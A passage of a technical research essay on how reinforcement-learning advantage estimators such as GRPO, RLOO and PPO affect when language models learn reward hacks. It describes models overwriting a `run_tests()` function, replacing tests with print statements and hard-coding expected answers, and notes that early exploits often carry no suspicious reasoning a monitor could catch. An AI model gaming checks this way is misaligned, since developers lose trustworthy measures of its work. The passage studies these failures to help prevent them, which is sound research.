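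These results can be consistent with an explained variance of 0.7 to 0.9, because a critic can reach a high figure by recognizing which problems are easy and which responses look good overall, even if it can't tell which step made the difference. Li, Yan and colleagues found that the critic for Qwen3-4B distinguished successful responses from failed ones, but its predictions stayed nearly flat within a response while the measured success rate jumped.

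They attribute the flatness partly to the critic's loss. If every token in a response has the same target R, the average squared error equals the squared error of the mean prediction plus the variance of the predictions within the response. Any rise or fall within a response therefore adds to the loss. Over enough data, the correct values still minimize the total loss, because responses share the same openings but end differently. In practice, neighbouring tokens also produce nearly identical updates, which makes it harder for the critic to learn a sharp change.

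Training the critic on only three or four well-separated tokens per response made its predictions less flat. With the 4-billion-parameter model, average accuracy on seven mathematics tests rose from 37.6% to 45.6%, compared with 39.3% for GRPO. With the 8-billion-parameter model, it rose only from 48.5% to 50.5%.

For an exploit, flat predictions mean that v and w are nearly equal. This would sharply reduce the push toward an exploit that begins early in a response at λ = 0.95, but would make no difference on average at λ = 1. However, a critic may detect an exploit much more easily than a good step in a proof, because an exploit often contains a recognizable piece of text, such as the name of the test function. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) observed that a PPO critic behaved more like a classifier of what the text was about than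 a checker of its correctness. The critic's value rose when the model adopted a promising approach, but did not fall at the step where an error occurred. A critic like this could learn quickly that `run_tests()` predicts a reward, so measurements on mathematics may overstate how long a critic would take to detect an exploit.

Better value estimates would shorten the delay further. Kazemnejad and colleagues replace the critic with nine extra continuations sampled from each intermediate step. If the model starts an exploit and all nine continuations pass, the estimated value rises to 1 and the starting step gets full credit the first time this happens. They report that the model learns legitimate solutions better than with PPO, but the more precise estimates would also help it learn an exploit.

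*VAPO* argues that critics raise the performance ceiling because they assign credit more precisely, reduce noise and generalize across samples. It reports 60.4 on AIME 2024, over 10 points above DAPO, a critic-free method based on GRPO. All three benefits could equally help an exploit grow once the critic has learned the exploit's value. *VAPO* also lets the probability of unlikely tokens rise further before clipping takes effect, and adds a loss that trains the model to imitate successful responses. Both changes aim to make better use of rare successes, which would include responses that the verifier wrongly passes.

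### Evidence on exploits under PPO

No controlled comparison of PPO with critic-free methods on a known verifier loophole appears to have been published. Moya et al. and Li et al., who ran the audit experiments in the LeetCode environment, used GRPO, as did Wong et al. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* compares GRPO, DAPO and RLOO, none of which has a critic.

The studies of PPO on reasoning tasks mostly assume that exploits are not a problem. Hu, Zhang and colleagues say that their simple reward leaves no room for reward hacking. Yuan and colleagues dropped the KL penalty because they considered a rule-based reward harder to exploit than a learned reward model. The studies report how critics affect accuracy, response length and stability, but they don't count responses that passed by cheating. They also describe collapses in which short or repetitive responses spread,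 but they give no sign that the verifier gave those responses higher rewards, so these collapses are not documented exploits.

The LeetCode environment would be a good place to fill this gap because it uses verl, which already includes GAE with an adjustable λ. Runs with λ = 1 and λ = 0.95 could record the critic's prediction just before and just after the model begins to write `run_tests()`. If the analysis here is right, exploits at λ = 1 should grow about as fast as under RLOO, provided neither run normalizes its advantages. At λ = 0.95, exploits that begin early in a response should stay rare until the critic's prediction starts to jump at `run_tests()`, and then grow quickly.

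## Competition from honest solutions and the chance of discovery

The calculations so far mostly follow one exploit on one prompt, with a fixed learning rate and no honest way to pass. In a real run, the optimizer rescales the gradient before updating the model, honest solutions are also rewarded, and an exploit can't be rewarded until the model samples it. Exploits can therefore start to grow at very different times under the same estimator.

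### What the optimizer leaves of the differences

Most trainers use AdamW, an optimizer that divides each parameter's update by a running measure of the size of that parameter's recent gradients. If all gradients double, the divisor doubles too, so the update stays the same. Fontana, Simoni and colleagues (2026) prove in *On the Hidden Objective Biases of Group-based Reinforcement Learning* that multiplying all rewards by a constant leaves AdamW's updates unchanged if there is no KL penalty and the small constant AdamW adds to the divisor is negligible. This added constant is usually 10⁻⁸, but some reinforcement-learning code uses 10⁻⁵, which can matter when gradients are small.

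A KL penalty breaks the invariance because the constant multiplies the reward part of the gradient but not the penalty. Removing standard-deviation scaling from GRPO at least halves the reward part, so the penalty becomes at least twice as strong relative to the reward if the KL coefficient stays the same.

Gradient clipping, which is separate from PPO's clipping of probability ratios, removes more of the difference in scale. Whenever the whole gradient is longer than a set limit, clipping shrinks it to that limit. If clipping applies at every step, gradients that differ only in scale become identical.

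AdamW can remove the effect of the size of a lone exploit's advantage on parameters that receive a gradient only when the exploit appears. With common decay rates of 0.9 and 0.99 for AdamW's two running averages, the first update to such a parameter is the learning rate times a factor of (1 − 0.9)/√(1 − 0.99), which equals 1. The advantage cancels, so advantages of 1 and 8 produce the same update. Most parameters also receive gradients from other rollouts, and for these the size of the exploit's advantage relative to the rest of the batch matters.

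The table shows the expected gradient from a prompt with success probability P. Within the batch, σ_B is the standard deviation of the original rewards and σ_C is that of the centred rewards.

| Estimator | Expected gradient |
|---|---|
| RLOO | ∇P |
| GRPO without std | (1 − 1/G) · ∇P |
| REINFORCE++ | ∇P/σ_B |
| REINFORCE++-baseline | (1 − 1/G) · ∇P/σ_C |
| PPO with an accurate critic | ∇P |
| GRPO | c(P) · ∇P |

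In a large batch, every estimator except standard GRPO uses the same multiplier for all prompts. Summed over the prompts, the expected updates of these estimators all point along the gradient of the average success probability. Standard GRPO's multiplier c(P) depends on the prompt and is larger where successes are rare.

Rescaling the whole gradient therefore does not remove the extra weight that GRPO gives a lone success relative to an evenly split group. As calculated earlier, this extra weight is a factor of 1.5 for groups of 8 and 4 for groups of 64.

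For example, take a step with 16 prompts. A lone exploit passes on one of them, five are evenly split between honest solutions and failures, and ten have only failures. The exploit's group then accounts for the following share of the total push:

| Group size | GRPO | RLOO or GRPO without std |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 11.7% | 8.0% |
| 16 | 8.8% | 4.5% |
| 64 | 4.7% | 1.2% |

If the five evenly split groups had also failed completely, the exploit's group would supply the entire gradient under both methods. Giving that group a lower relative weight therefore helps only when honest solutions supply the rest of the gradient.

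Ge, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Why GRPO Needs Normalization*, measured how this weighting affects honest learning, using AdamW and groups of 8. On the harder part of GSM8K, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B finished at 87.1% accuracy with division by the group's standard deviation, 85.3% with division by the batch's standard deviation and 84.2% with no division. The gap between group division and no division had been about 7 points at step 300 of 500. A 7-billion-parameter model that could already solve 68% of its training problems finished at 85.9%, 85.4% and 86.1%, in the same order, and these differences were too small to separate from the variation between seeds.

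The gap at the smaller scale suggests that reweighting by a factor of at most 1.5 can speed up learning on hard problems, even when AdamW cancels the common scale. It would probably also speed up learning of a rare exploit on such a problem. But the effect is modest and inconsistent across experiments, since Khatri and colleagues found little difference between normalization methods with a larger model.

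### Honest solutions on the same prompt

In Moya and colleagues' simplest case, with one logit for each class, a rare exploit becomes less likely relative to a common honest solution with the same reward. For example, suppose a prompt has three possible responses: an honest solution with probability h, an exploit with probability x and a failure with probability f. The expected pushes on their logits are hf, xf and −(h + x)f.

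The exploit's logit always rises, but its probability rises only if its logit gains more than the probability-weighted average of all three. For an exploit much rarer than the honest solution, the relative growth rate is approximately

(1/x) · dx/dt = η · h(1 − h)(1 − 2h).

This is positive when h is below one half and negative when h is above it. At first, training mostly moves probability away from failures, and the exploit gets a small part of it. Once failures are scarce, some of the probability the honest solution gains comes from the exploit.

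Starting from 20% honest solutions and 0.1% exploits, the probabilities develop as follows:

| Honest solutions | Exploit |
|---|---|
| 20% | 0.100% |
| 50% | 0.125% |
| 90% | 0.075% |
| 99% | 0.025% |

The exploit's logit rises by only about 0.005 in total. The expected update to that logit is positive throughout, but the exploit's final probability still falls. The estimator doesn't cause this fall, because on a single prompt it changes only how fast the policy moves along its path.

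The result depends on which response is more common at the start:

| Honest solutions at the start | What happens to an exploit that starts at 0.1% |
|---|---|
| 0% | It approaches 100% |
| 0.05% | It approaches 100% |
| 0.2% | It rises to about 2.8%, then falls toward zero |
| 20% | It rises to about 0.125%, then falls toward zero |

In the third row, the exploit becomes 28 times more common before it declines, and a few lucky samples could reverse the result. The decline is slow even in the last row. Once the honest solution dominates, the exploit's probability falls as one over the square root of training time, so halving it takes four times as much training.

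### An exploit that works on many prompts

This protection depends on the exploit having a separate logit for each prompt. An exploit such as overwriting `run_tests()` works on every problem in the LeetCode environment, so the model may learn it as one general behavior.

Suppose that all prompts share the part of the exploit's logit that training changes. Rewards on problems the model cannot solve honestly then raise the exploit's logit on every prompt. A rise of 6.9 takes the exploit from 0.1% to 50% on an unsolved problem. It would do the same on a problem that the model solves honestly 90% of the time if the honest solution's logit stayed fixed. That logit does rise, but more and more slowly, because the push on it is proportional to the remaining share of failures. The exploit can therefore grow on hard problems and then replace honest solutions on easy ones. Shared parameters can also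 cause the leakage described earlier, where learning honest solutions favours the exploit.

Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), in *SimHack*, looked for such effects between prompts. They recorded 325 training runs of Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-4B, most of them in the LeetCode environment with the `run_tests()` loophole. In the other runs, the loophole let a program pass by satisfying only the examples in the problem statement. They then fitted a simulator that estimates how much reinforcing an exploit on one prompt raises the exploit rate on others.

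Failure frequency alone did not determine which prompts had the largest estimated effect. In the examples-only environment, the highest-ranked prompt produced a program that returned stored answers for three inputs and 0 for everything else. Such hard-coding was at first much rarer than ordinary wrong programs that happened to pass the examples, but it later became the dominant behaviour.

Ge and colleagues found that the gradients of different GSM8K problems were nearly perpendicular at the start of training and became more strongly related later. When gradients are nearly perpendicular, a small training step on one problem hardly affects the others. If the same happens in code training, treating the competition on each prompt as separate may be more accurate early in training than later.

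### GRPO's preference for likely solutions

The three-response model favours a common solution over a rare one with the same reward.

He, Fried and Welleck (2025), in *Rewarding the Unlikely*, observed this pattern with GRPO. They trained a model to write proofs in Lean, sampling 32 attempts per theorem. Lean's checker accepts only valid proofs. They ranked each theorem's correct proofs by their probability under the original model. Training tended to raise the probability of the most likely correct proofs but almost never raised that of the least likely ones. They call this rank bias and found it again in a small artificial task with 128 possible actions.

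He et al. point out that the GRPO loss itself does not favour likely solutions, and they suspect that the optimizer causes the bias towards them. In the three-response model, plain gradient steps on logits already produce this bias, which suggests another cause.

Rank bias should slow the growth of a rare exploit when the model often solves the same prompt honestly, but not when the exploit is the most likely response that passes. The measurements also concern individual proofs, whereas an exploit is a class of responses. Thousands of different programs may overwrite the tests in the same way, and reinforcing one can make the others more likely, even if each is unlikely by itself.

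He et al. tested two remedies for rank bias, both of which would strengthen a rare exploit relative to a common honest solution if the verifier were faulty. The first reduced the reward of a correct proof by up to a quarter if it was among the most likely in its group, which gives rare solutions a relative bonus. The second was to make two or three updates per batch. The early updates push likely solutions past PPO's clipping limit, so the later ones act on unlikely solutions. With two updates and a stronger KL penalty, the model solved 8,008 of 9,600 training theorems, compared with 7,860 under the default settings. Adding the modified reward raised this to 8,065.

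### Changing the strength of the competition

Several experiments have changed how much reward honest solutions earn, but none varied the estimator. Wong and colleagues, Deng and colleagues, and Wu and Tang (*When Reward Hacking Rebounds*, 2026) all used GRPO with standard-deviation scaling.

In the most direct test, Wu and Tang trained Phi-4-mini-instruct and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on LeetCode problems and let the models rewrite the test function. Many rollouts rewrote it from the first step, but usually failed because their code could not pass the assertions in their new tests. The models then mostly attempted honest solutions until about step 25. After that, they increasingly replaced the tests with print statements, which always passed.

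Wu and Tang varied the competition from honest solutions by limiting how many correct rollouts could contribute to each update. As they lowered the limit from 50 to 10, the period of honest attempts became shorter and successful exploits took over sooner in both models. On easier problems with no limit, Phi-4-mini-instruct kept solving problems honestly, while Llama, which solved fewer of them, still switched to exploits.

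The limit weakens honest learning without changing the problems or the exploit's reward. Standard-deviation scaling has a similar effect when each exploit is the only success in its group and honest solutions come from groups split evenly between success and failure, because it reduces the relative weight of the honest solutions. The experiment therefore gives some reason to expect an earlier onset of exploitation with scaling than without it, even after adjusting the learning rate.

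Wong and colleagues varied the difficulty of the training problems. Qwen3-4B initially solved 20% of the hard set, 38% of the medium set and 49% of the easy set. Without a monitor, all ten runs on the hard set ended in reward hacking, compared with six of ten on the easy set, where hacking also began about 70 steps later. After training, the models' honest performance was on average 4 percentage points higher with the easy set than with the hard set, even among runs that ended in hacking. This improvement is better evidence of a useful delay than the later onset alone.

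Extending the easy runs to 800 steps hardly changed the hacking rate, so the lower rate did not just reflect a short delay. In the three-response model, a rare exploit stops gaining probability once the probability of honest solutions reaches one half, which is close to the easy set's starting average of 49%. But that average can include many problems that the policy never solves, and a general exploit could still grow on those, which may be why some of the easy runs ended in hacking.

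The order of the problems also affects onset. Deng and colleagues used their simulator to choose four orders predicted to delay it. In real training, onset came 96.6% later on average than with four standard orders, but the share of correct solutions without an exploit just before onset was only 4.7% higher in relative terms. Starting with easy problems led to an earlier onset than many other orders. They suggest that an easy-first order concentrates hard problems late in training, when there are few honest successes to compete with the exploit.

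*Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026), a report from the training-tools company Prime Intellect, tests a different kind of competition, in which one response can both do the honest work and use the exploit. Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct had to write text that followed visible rules, such as using no commas, and the reward also included a hidden bonus for using the word "silver".

| Visible task | Steps until half the hidden reward was earned |
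|---|---|
| Pass every rule, almost impossible | 38 |
| Only the easiest rule, already solved | 47 |
| Pass any one rule, already solved | 51 |
| Average over all rules | 58 |
| Average over seven rules | 77 |

The word spread fastest when the model couldn't improve on the visible task, either because it was too hard or because the model had already mastered it. Prime Intellect's explanation is that the visible reward and the hidden bonus compete for a limited learning signal, so the bonus drives learning when the visible reward is flat.

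Dividing by the group's standard deviation could produce the same order. When all responses get the same visible score, only the hidden word varies, and the division enlarges its advantage. When visible scores also vary, the divisor is larger, so the word's advantage is smaller. Under RLOO, the word's average contribution to the gradient would not depend on the other scores if they were unrelated to it, although AdamW might restore some of the difference when it scales the updates. Prime Intellect mentions a group average without naming the estimator, so it is unclear which explanation applies.

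### The chance of sampling an exploit

None of this competition involves the exploit until the model samples it. If its probability is p in each rollout, the chance that it appears at least once in N rollouts is 1 − (1 − p)^N. With 256 rollouts per step, this gives:

| Probability in each rollout | Chance in one step | Chance in 200 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 23% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 2.5% | 99.4% |
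| 1 in 100,000 | 0.26% | 40% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.026% | 5% |

The estimator does not appear in this formula because it acts only after the model has produced its responses, but it can change p indirectly. For instance, when every rollout for a prompt fails, the basic variant of REINFORCE++ still pushes the failures down, which slightly raises the exploit's probability. For an exploit at 1 in 10,000, the resulting push is only on the order of 0.0001, too small to affect its discovery much. Learning on other prompts could change p more.

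Changing how often each prompt is sampled has a larger effect. Ge and colleagues propose a version of GRPO that samples each prompt in proportion to a running estimate of its rewards' standard deviation. In the ideal version, this cancels the extra weight from dividing by the standard deviation, so the expected update has the same direction as under RLOO. In practice, the estimate starts at 0.5 and falls by 10% whenever all rollouts for the prompt fail. After ten such failures it is 0.17, and the trainer will select the prompt less often than prompts with mixed results. This equally reduces the chances of finding an exploit and a first honest solution on a hard prompt.

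More rollouts per prompt make an exploit easier to find but do not necessarily speed up its average growth. With 16 prompts per step, increasing the rollouts per prompt from 16 to 64 raises the chance of sampling an exploit that occurs in 1 in 10,000 rollouts from 2.5% to 9.7% per step. Each rollout then has only a quarter of the weight in the average gradient. Under RLOO these two effects cancel, so the expected update toward the exploit stays the same. Under GRPO the expected update roughly doubles, because the advantage of a lone success in a group roughly doubles.

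Deng and colleagues found that exploitation began earlier with more rollouts per prompt, which they attribute to discovery of the exploit and its subsequent reinforcement. Because they used GRPO, its larger advantages may explain part of the acceleration. Larger batches also produce less noisy gradients, so AdamW may take larger steps in the direction that consistently favours the exploit. Repeating the comparison with RLOO would help separate these causes.

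### Luck after the first exploit

Two baselines can give the same average update but lead to different results in individual runs. Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020) show this in *Beyond variance reduction* with a task where three actions earn 1, 0.7 and 0. The best action starts with a probability of about 0.6%. They use natural policy gradient, which in this setting divides the change to an action's logit by the action's probability, so rare actions get very large updates.

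Two baselines, one 0.5 above and one 0.5 below the baseline that minimizes the variance of the updates, give the same average update and the same variance. With the lower baseline, some of the 15 runs got stuck on the action that earns 0.7. With the higher one, all of them found the best action, although learning could be slower.

A low baseline gives most sampled actions a positive advantage, so the model tends to repeat actions it has already tried. Chung and colleagues call this committal behaviour. With a high baseline, a mediocre action gets a negative advantage, which leaves more probability for alternatives. *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization* (2021) measures committal behaviour by how quickly an action's probability approaches 1 if the model samples only that action. It proves that an algorithm is certain to eventually find the best action only if it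 commits slowly to inferior ones.

*The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) proves that natural policy gradient finds the best action with probability 1 if the baseline is the current average reward and the learning rate is suitable. Without a baseline, it can get stuck forever. The baseline helps by making updates less aggressive, which keeps the best action's probability from vanishing. The variance is unbounded with or without a baseline.

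When the verifier is faulty, the exploit may be the highest-reward action. If an exploit earns 1 and the honest solution earns 0.7, these guarantees imply that training with a good baseline will eventually find the exploit. Training with a committal baseline might by luck settle on the honest solution first, but it could also settle on a poor response and miss a better honest one.

The baselines of RLOO, GRPO and PPO all approximate the average reward on the prompt, so they tend to avoid committal behaviour. The basic variant of REINFORCE++ uses the average over the whole batch, which can be much lower than the average on an easy prompt. Suppose all 16 rollouts for a prompt pass, 15 honestly and one by an exploit, while half the rollouts in the batch fail. RLOO and GRPO give each of the 16 an advantage of zero, so they make no change on this prompt, while REINFORCE++ gives each an advantage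 of +1.

On average, this does not change the balance between honest solutions and exploits, but individual updates raise the probability of whichever response appeared more often than expected. The balance can therefore drift, so a rare exploit may disappear in one run and spread in another. Averaging over many rollouts keeps the drift small. The theoretical results assume a separate logit for each action and one sample per update, so they don't show how large the effect would be in a language model.

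### Starting frequency and onset

Prime Intellect also measured how quickly words with different initial frequencies spread. The model wrote stories about an ancient forest, and each run rewarded one hidden word. The last two columns below are calculated from the growth laws in the second section and scaled to match the first row.

| Word | Starting frequency | Steps to 50% | Law with ideal division | Law without division |
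|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 11 | 11 | 11 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 18 | 27 | 47 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 44 | 51 | 147 |
| Copper | 0.31% | 45 | 63 | 220 |
| Tuesday | 0.16% | over 100 | 87 | 421 |

"Tuesday" had reached 47.7% by step 100. The results are much closer to the law with ideal division, but they do not show that the estimator caused them, because AdamW can also enlarge the small gradients of rare words, and some words fit a forest story more naturally than others.

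The lowest frequencies are also uncertain. All are multiples of 1 in 640, which suggests that "Tuesday" appeared only once in the initial sample. Prime Intellect concludes that no exploit is too rare to grow, but the experiment did not test frequencies low enough for discovery to be the main obstacle. A word with a probability of 1 in 10,000 would have had a 28% chance of never appearing in the run's 12,800 responses.

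Such low probabilities are hard to measure. The research group EleutherAI tried to estimate them for coding exploits in GPT-OSS-20b by importance sampling. This method starts the model's reasoning with text that makes an exploit more likely, then corrects for how unlikely the model was to write that text itself. The model had learned the exploits from examples through supervised fine-tuning, which uses no advantage estimator.

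At the first checkpoint, the method estimated an exploit rate of 3 in a billion, while direct sampling gave about 2.9 in 10,000. Over 200 steps with 256 rollouts each, the estimated rate would give a 0.015% chance of seeing any exploit, while the measured rate would produce about 15 exploits. Early estimates were too low by two to five orders of magnitude, so a low estimate is not evidence that a training run is safe.

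The method failed partly because it looked for deliberate cheating. In 62.5% of the 56 successful exploits at one early checkpoint, the model's reasoning contained no words about exploiting or bypassing the check. By a later checkpoint, this share had fallen to 16.7%. Early exploits often seem to be accidents in ordinary attempts, which a search for suspicious reasoning would miss.

Even an accurate estimate of the starting rate would not be enough to predict onset. Deng and colleagues found that a model with a higher initial exploit rate could reach onset later than one with a lower rate. Onset also varied considerably between runs with identical settings. When they repeatedly split ten such runs into two sets of five, the median onsets of the two sets differed by 23.5% on average across eight training setups, and by 44.5% in the most variable setup. Someone comparing two estimators with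 five seeds each could easily mistake a difference of that size for an effect of the estimator.

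## Cases in which the end point changes

In the calculations so far, every estimator pushes the model in the same direction when an exploit always passes. These calculations assume that a response either passes or fails, that the same response always earns the same reward, and that this reward does not depend on the other rollouts in the group. When one of these assumptions fails, changing the estimator can change what the model ends up learning.

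Most of the difference comes from dividing by the group's standard deviation σ, which gives more influence to groups whose rewards vary little. If some groups make a behaviour more likely and others make it less likely, this can change whether the behaviour becomes more or less likely overall.

### Small bonuses among failures

Many trainers add small bonuses or penalties, such as those for format or brevity, to the main reward. Suppose all eight rollouts in a group fail, but one earns a bonus of 0.01.

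| Estimator | Advantage of the failure with the bonus | Advantage of a success in an evenly split group |
|---|---|---|
| RLOO | 0.01 | 0.57 |
| GRPO without std | 0.009 | 0.5 |
| GRPO | 2.65 | 1 |

A bonus of 0.001 would also get an advantage of 2.65 under GRPO. The advantage would be much smaller only if the bonus were close to the constant that trainers add to σ, often 10⁻⁶.

Standard-deviation scaling can reverse what the model learns. Suppose the model can either attempt a task, with a 5% chance of earning 1 point, or give up and collect 0.01. Attempting earns five times as much on average. If the model currently gives up half the time, the expected push toward giving up is −0.01 under RLOO and about +0.35 under GRPO with groups of 8. About 82% of the groups contain no success, and in those groups giving up earns the highest reward. The signs are the same at any mix of the two behaviours,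 so RLOO trains the model to always attempt the task, while GRPO trains it to always give up. At an even mix, GRPO would favour attempting only if attempts succeeded more than about 26% of the time.

Wang observed such a reversal in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks in which completing a task earns 10 points. At each step the model also predicted features of its next observation and earned a bonus of 0.1 times the change in its accuracy since the previous step. Most of these changes cancel, so the bonuses in one attempt total at most 0.1, or 1% of the reward for success.

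The trainer calculated σ over all the steps of four attempts, up to 200 values, which allows advantages of up to about 14. In groups without a success, Wang measured advantages with magnitudes of 5 to 9 when dividing by σ and about 0.1 without the division. All eleven runs that kept both the bonus and the division collapsed. In ALFWorld, the models learned to predict the next observation almost perfectly but completed almost no tasks. One collapsed model repeated its previous action 93% of the time, which makes the next observation easy to predict. Cutting the bonus to a tenth did not prevent the collapse.

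The table shows success rates near the end of training for Qwen3-4B.

| Estimator | With the prediction bonus | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 1.0% | 49.5% |
| GRPO without std | 51.6% | 52.6% |
| RLOO | 40.6% | 44.8% |
| REINFORCE++ | 48.4% | 55.2% |
| PPO | 37.5% | – |

Most of these figures come from a single run, so noise may explain the smaller differences but not the collapse, which is far too large. REINFORCE++ also divides by a standard deviation, but computes it over the whole batch, where successes on other tasks keep it large.

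The timing of the change also matters. When Wang removed the division by the standard deviation from a run that had already collapsed, the model completed no tasks in the next 50 steps, which left no successes for any estimator to reinforce.

In another run, Wang replaced the bonus with random amounts of the same variance. Success fell to 23.4%, but the model did not collapse. Amplified noise is therefore harmful by itself, but full collapse seems to require a bonus that the model can learn to collect.

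In *The Filter Metric is Safety-Critical*, Yu (2026) found the same problem with a length penalty. A correct answer earned 1 point, and every answer lost up to 0.3 points for length, so the shortest wrong answer scored highest among the wrong answers. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct started at about 71.5% accuracy on GSM8K. After 40 steps of GRPO, it averaged 8.0% over four runs, and its responses had shrunk to between 3 and 18 tokens. In a run without division by the standard deviation, it finished at 71.8%. On harder mathematics problems, a 7-billion-parameter model fell to 0% with the division and rose from 51% to 67.5% without it.

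Yu also kept the division by the standard deviation but dropped every group whose answers were all correct or all incorrect. Accuracy then reached 75.4% on GSM8K and 64.7% for the larger model. Dropping only groups with identical total rewards did not help, because differences in length made the total rewards differ within almost every group. A trainer that discards uniform groups therefore avoids this effect only if it compares task results.

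Some amplified bonuses do less damage. In single runs, Yu instead favoured the longest wrong answers or those in the expected format, and accuracy stayed above 73%. Yu attributes the difference to extreme shortening, which removes the answer, whereas padding or formatting leaves it intact.

In Wang's and Yu's collapsed runs, the model ended with a lower average reward than it could have earned by doing the task. An exploit that passes the verifier, by contrast, does not lower the model's reward. If an exploit earns only a side bonus and spoils the main task, no longer dividing by the standard deviation can eliminate the pressure toward it.

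### Uncertain outcomes

The same response can earn different rewards when the outcome it is judged against is random. Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, trained models to estimate the probability of an event from records of whether it happened. The reward was the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual outcome. On average, a model earns the most by stating the true probability.

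All rollouts in a group face the same outcome. Suppose that an event happens 70% of the time and the predictions cluster around a value q with a small spread s. If the event happens, the reward rises with the prediction at a rate of 1/q. If it doesn't, the reward falls at a rate of 1/(1 − q). Without the division, the upward and downward pushes balance when

0.7/q = 0.3/(1 − q),

which gives q = 0.7, the true probability.

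The standard deviation of the rewards is about s/q if the event happens and s/(1 − q) if it doesn't. Dividing by it cancels q, leaving an upward push of 0.7/s and a downward push of 0.3/s. The upward push is always larger, so the predictions keep rising until they reach the highest value available. A confident prediction that turns out wrong loses a lot of reward, but the division removes the extra weight of that loss.

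Bereket and Leskovec derive the same weights, 1/σ for each outcome, and their experimental results match the derivation. The table shows the calibration error, the average gap between the predicted probability and how often the event happened.

| Estimator | Simulated events | Gene experiments |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.239 | 0.292 |
| GRPO without std | 0.002 | 0.036 |
| RLOO | 0.002 | 0.040 |
| PPO | 0.005 | 0.038 |

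In the simulation, GRPO learned to give the highest available probability to events that were more likely than not, and the lowest to all others. In the gene experiments, Qwen3-4B estimated the chance that suppressing a gene would strongly affect a given pattern of activity in cells. All four versions of the model predicted the more likely outcome with 67 to 68% accuracy, so a developer who tracked only accuracy would have missed the difference in their probability estimates. The reward on validation data began to fall early in the GRPO run, which confirms that GRPO was not maximizing it.

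PPO's clipping was not responsible. In the simulation, Bereket and Leskovec got nearly the same results with one update per batch, where clipping has no effect, as with ten updates under a very tight clip.

### Rewards that depend on the rest of the group

Some trainers reward a response for differing from the others in its group, to keep the model's answers varied. The group mean is then no longer a neutral baseline, because each response can change the other responses' rewards, which are part of that mean.

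If a group of two responses earns a bonus for giving different answers, either both receive it or neither does. Subtracting the group mean cancels the bonus, so the model learns as if there were none. Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026) prove a general version of this result in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament*. To maximize the group's average reward, an update should give a response's effect on the others' rewards a weight of +1. RLOO and GRPO without standard-deviation scaling give it a weight of −1/(G − 1), where G is the group size, so they penalize a response for raising the others' rewards. The weight is zero with a baseline that does not depend on the group, such as PPO's critic, and close to zero with REINFORCE++'s batch mean when the batch is large.

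Gao and colleagues work out where training settles when four answers have qualities of 1, 0.5, 0.2 and 0, and each response also earns a bonus equal to the share of the other rollouts that gave a different answer. Their formulas and numerical calculations give these final probabilities for the best answer:

| Method | Groups of 4 | Groups of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Maximizing the group's average reward | 0.54 | 0.54 |
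| Baseline independent of the group | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| RLOO or GRPO without std | 0.875 | 0.79 |
| GRPO | 0.69 | 0.71 |

Dividing by the standard deviation changes the end point by up to 0.19. A trained 9-billion-parameter model settled at 0.695 with groups of 4 and 0.717 with groups of 8, both close to the predictions for GRPO.

Dividing by the standard deviation brings GRPO closer to the best result in this example, but not in general. Gao and colleagues also trained the model to reproduce the distribution of answers in international opinion surveys. With groups of 4, the squared error was 0.207 with the division and 0.181 without it, compared with 0.197 before training. An estimator with the correct weight of +1 reached 0.074. Removing the division does not solve this problem, because subtracting the group mean already changes the objective.

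A verifier that checks each program separately avoids the problem because no response affects another's reward. But if the trainer adds a diversity bonus, a rare exploit may get extra reward for being unusual and lose it as the exploit becomes common. The exploit's final frequency could then depend on the estimator.

### Exploits that pass every time

An exploit that always earns the highest available reward scores above the group mean in every group with mixed rewards. Groups with a success push down the logit for giving up, but no group pushes down the exploit's logit unless something else opposes the reward, such as a KL penalty. The choice of estimator therefore can't shift a balance between upward and downward pushes, as it can for giving up.

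This changes once the exploit sometimes earns less than an honest failure, for example because a stronger check catches it.

### Penalties for caught exploits

In the audit experiments of Li and colleagues, the penalty for a caught exploit mirrors the reward for passing. In the LeetCode environment, a pass earns 3 points more than the 0.5 for a failed program that compiles, and a caught exploit earns 3 points less, or −2.5. Take a group with four exploits and twelve such failures, and suppose that the trainer audits every pass:

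| Estimator | Advantage of an exploit before the audit | After the audit |
|---|---|---|
| RLOO | 2.4 | −2.4 |
| GRPO without std | 2.25 | −2.25 |
| GRPO | 1.73 | −1.73 |

The penalty reverses the push toward the exploit because it reflects every reward in the group around 0.5. Each reward's difference from the mean changes sign but keeps its size, and the standard deviation stays the same. If a caught exploit earned 0.5 instead, all 16 rewards would be equal and every advantage would be zero, so the audit would remove the push toward the exploit in that group without creating a push away from it.

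This difference affected training even when Li and colleagues audited every pass. In three runs that gave caught exploits a reward of 0.5, exploits still made up 21.1%, 1.4% and 8.4% of rollouts in the last ten of 40 steps. With a reward of −2.5, there were none. When they audited only a third of the passes, the −2.5 reward nearly eliminated exploits only if the audits started with the groups that had the fewest passes. Random audits left exploits at 36 to 56%, compared with 53% in a run without audits.

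All these LeetCode runs divided by the group's standard deviation. With random audits, that can decide whether a larger penalty helps. Suppose that the trainer audits 40% of the groups at random and gives caught exploits −11.5, which is 12 points below a failure. For groups that contain only exploits and failures, an exploit's average advantage is then proportional to

- 0.6 × 3 − 0.4 × 12 = −3 without the division, and
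- 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 1 = +0.2 with it.

Dividing by the standard deviation gives the caught and uncaught exploits advantages of equal size, however large the penalty is. Under GRPO, random audits would therefore have to cover more than half of such groups for training to discourage the exploit overall. Under RLOO, a larger penalty can make up for fewer audits. The division had the same effect in the probability experiments, where it removed the extra weight of a rare, large loss.

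Li and colleagues did two training runs with this penalty and audit rate, dividing by the standard deviation, and neither suppressed the exploit. Real groups also contain honest solutions, and Li and colleagues calculated that the push was very close to zero for the actual mix of groups. They did not repeat the runs without the division.

One experiment in Countdown-Code made such a comparison, using Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. It audited each passing rollout with 28% probability and increased the penalty for a caught exploit to make up for those it missed. A caught exploit earned about −5.9, while an unaudited pass earned 1.2. Without division by the standard deviation, the expected update is the same as if every pass had been audited with the mirrored penalty.

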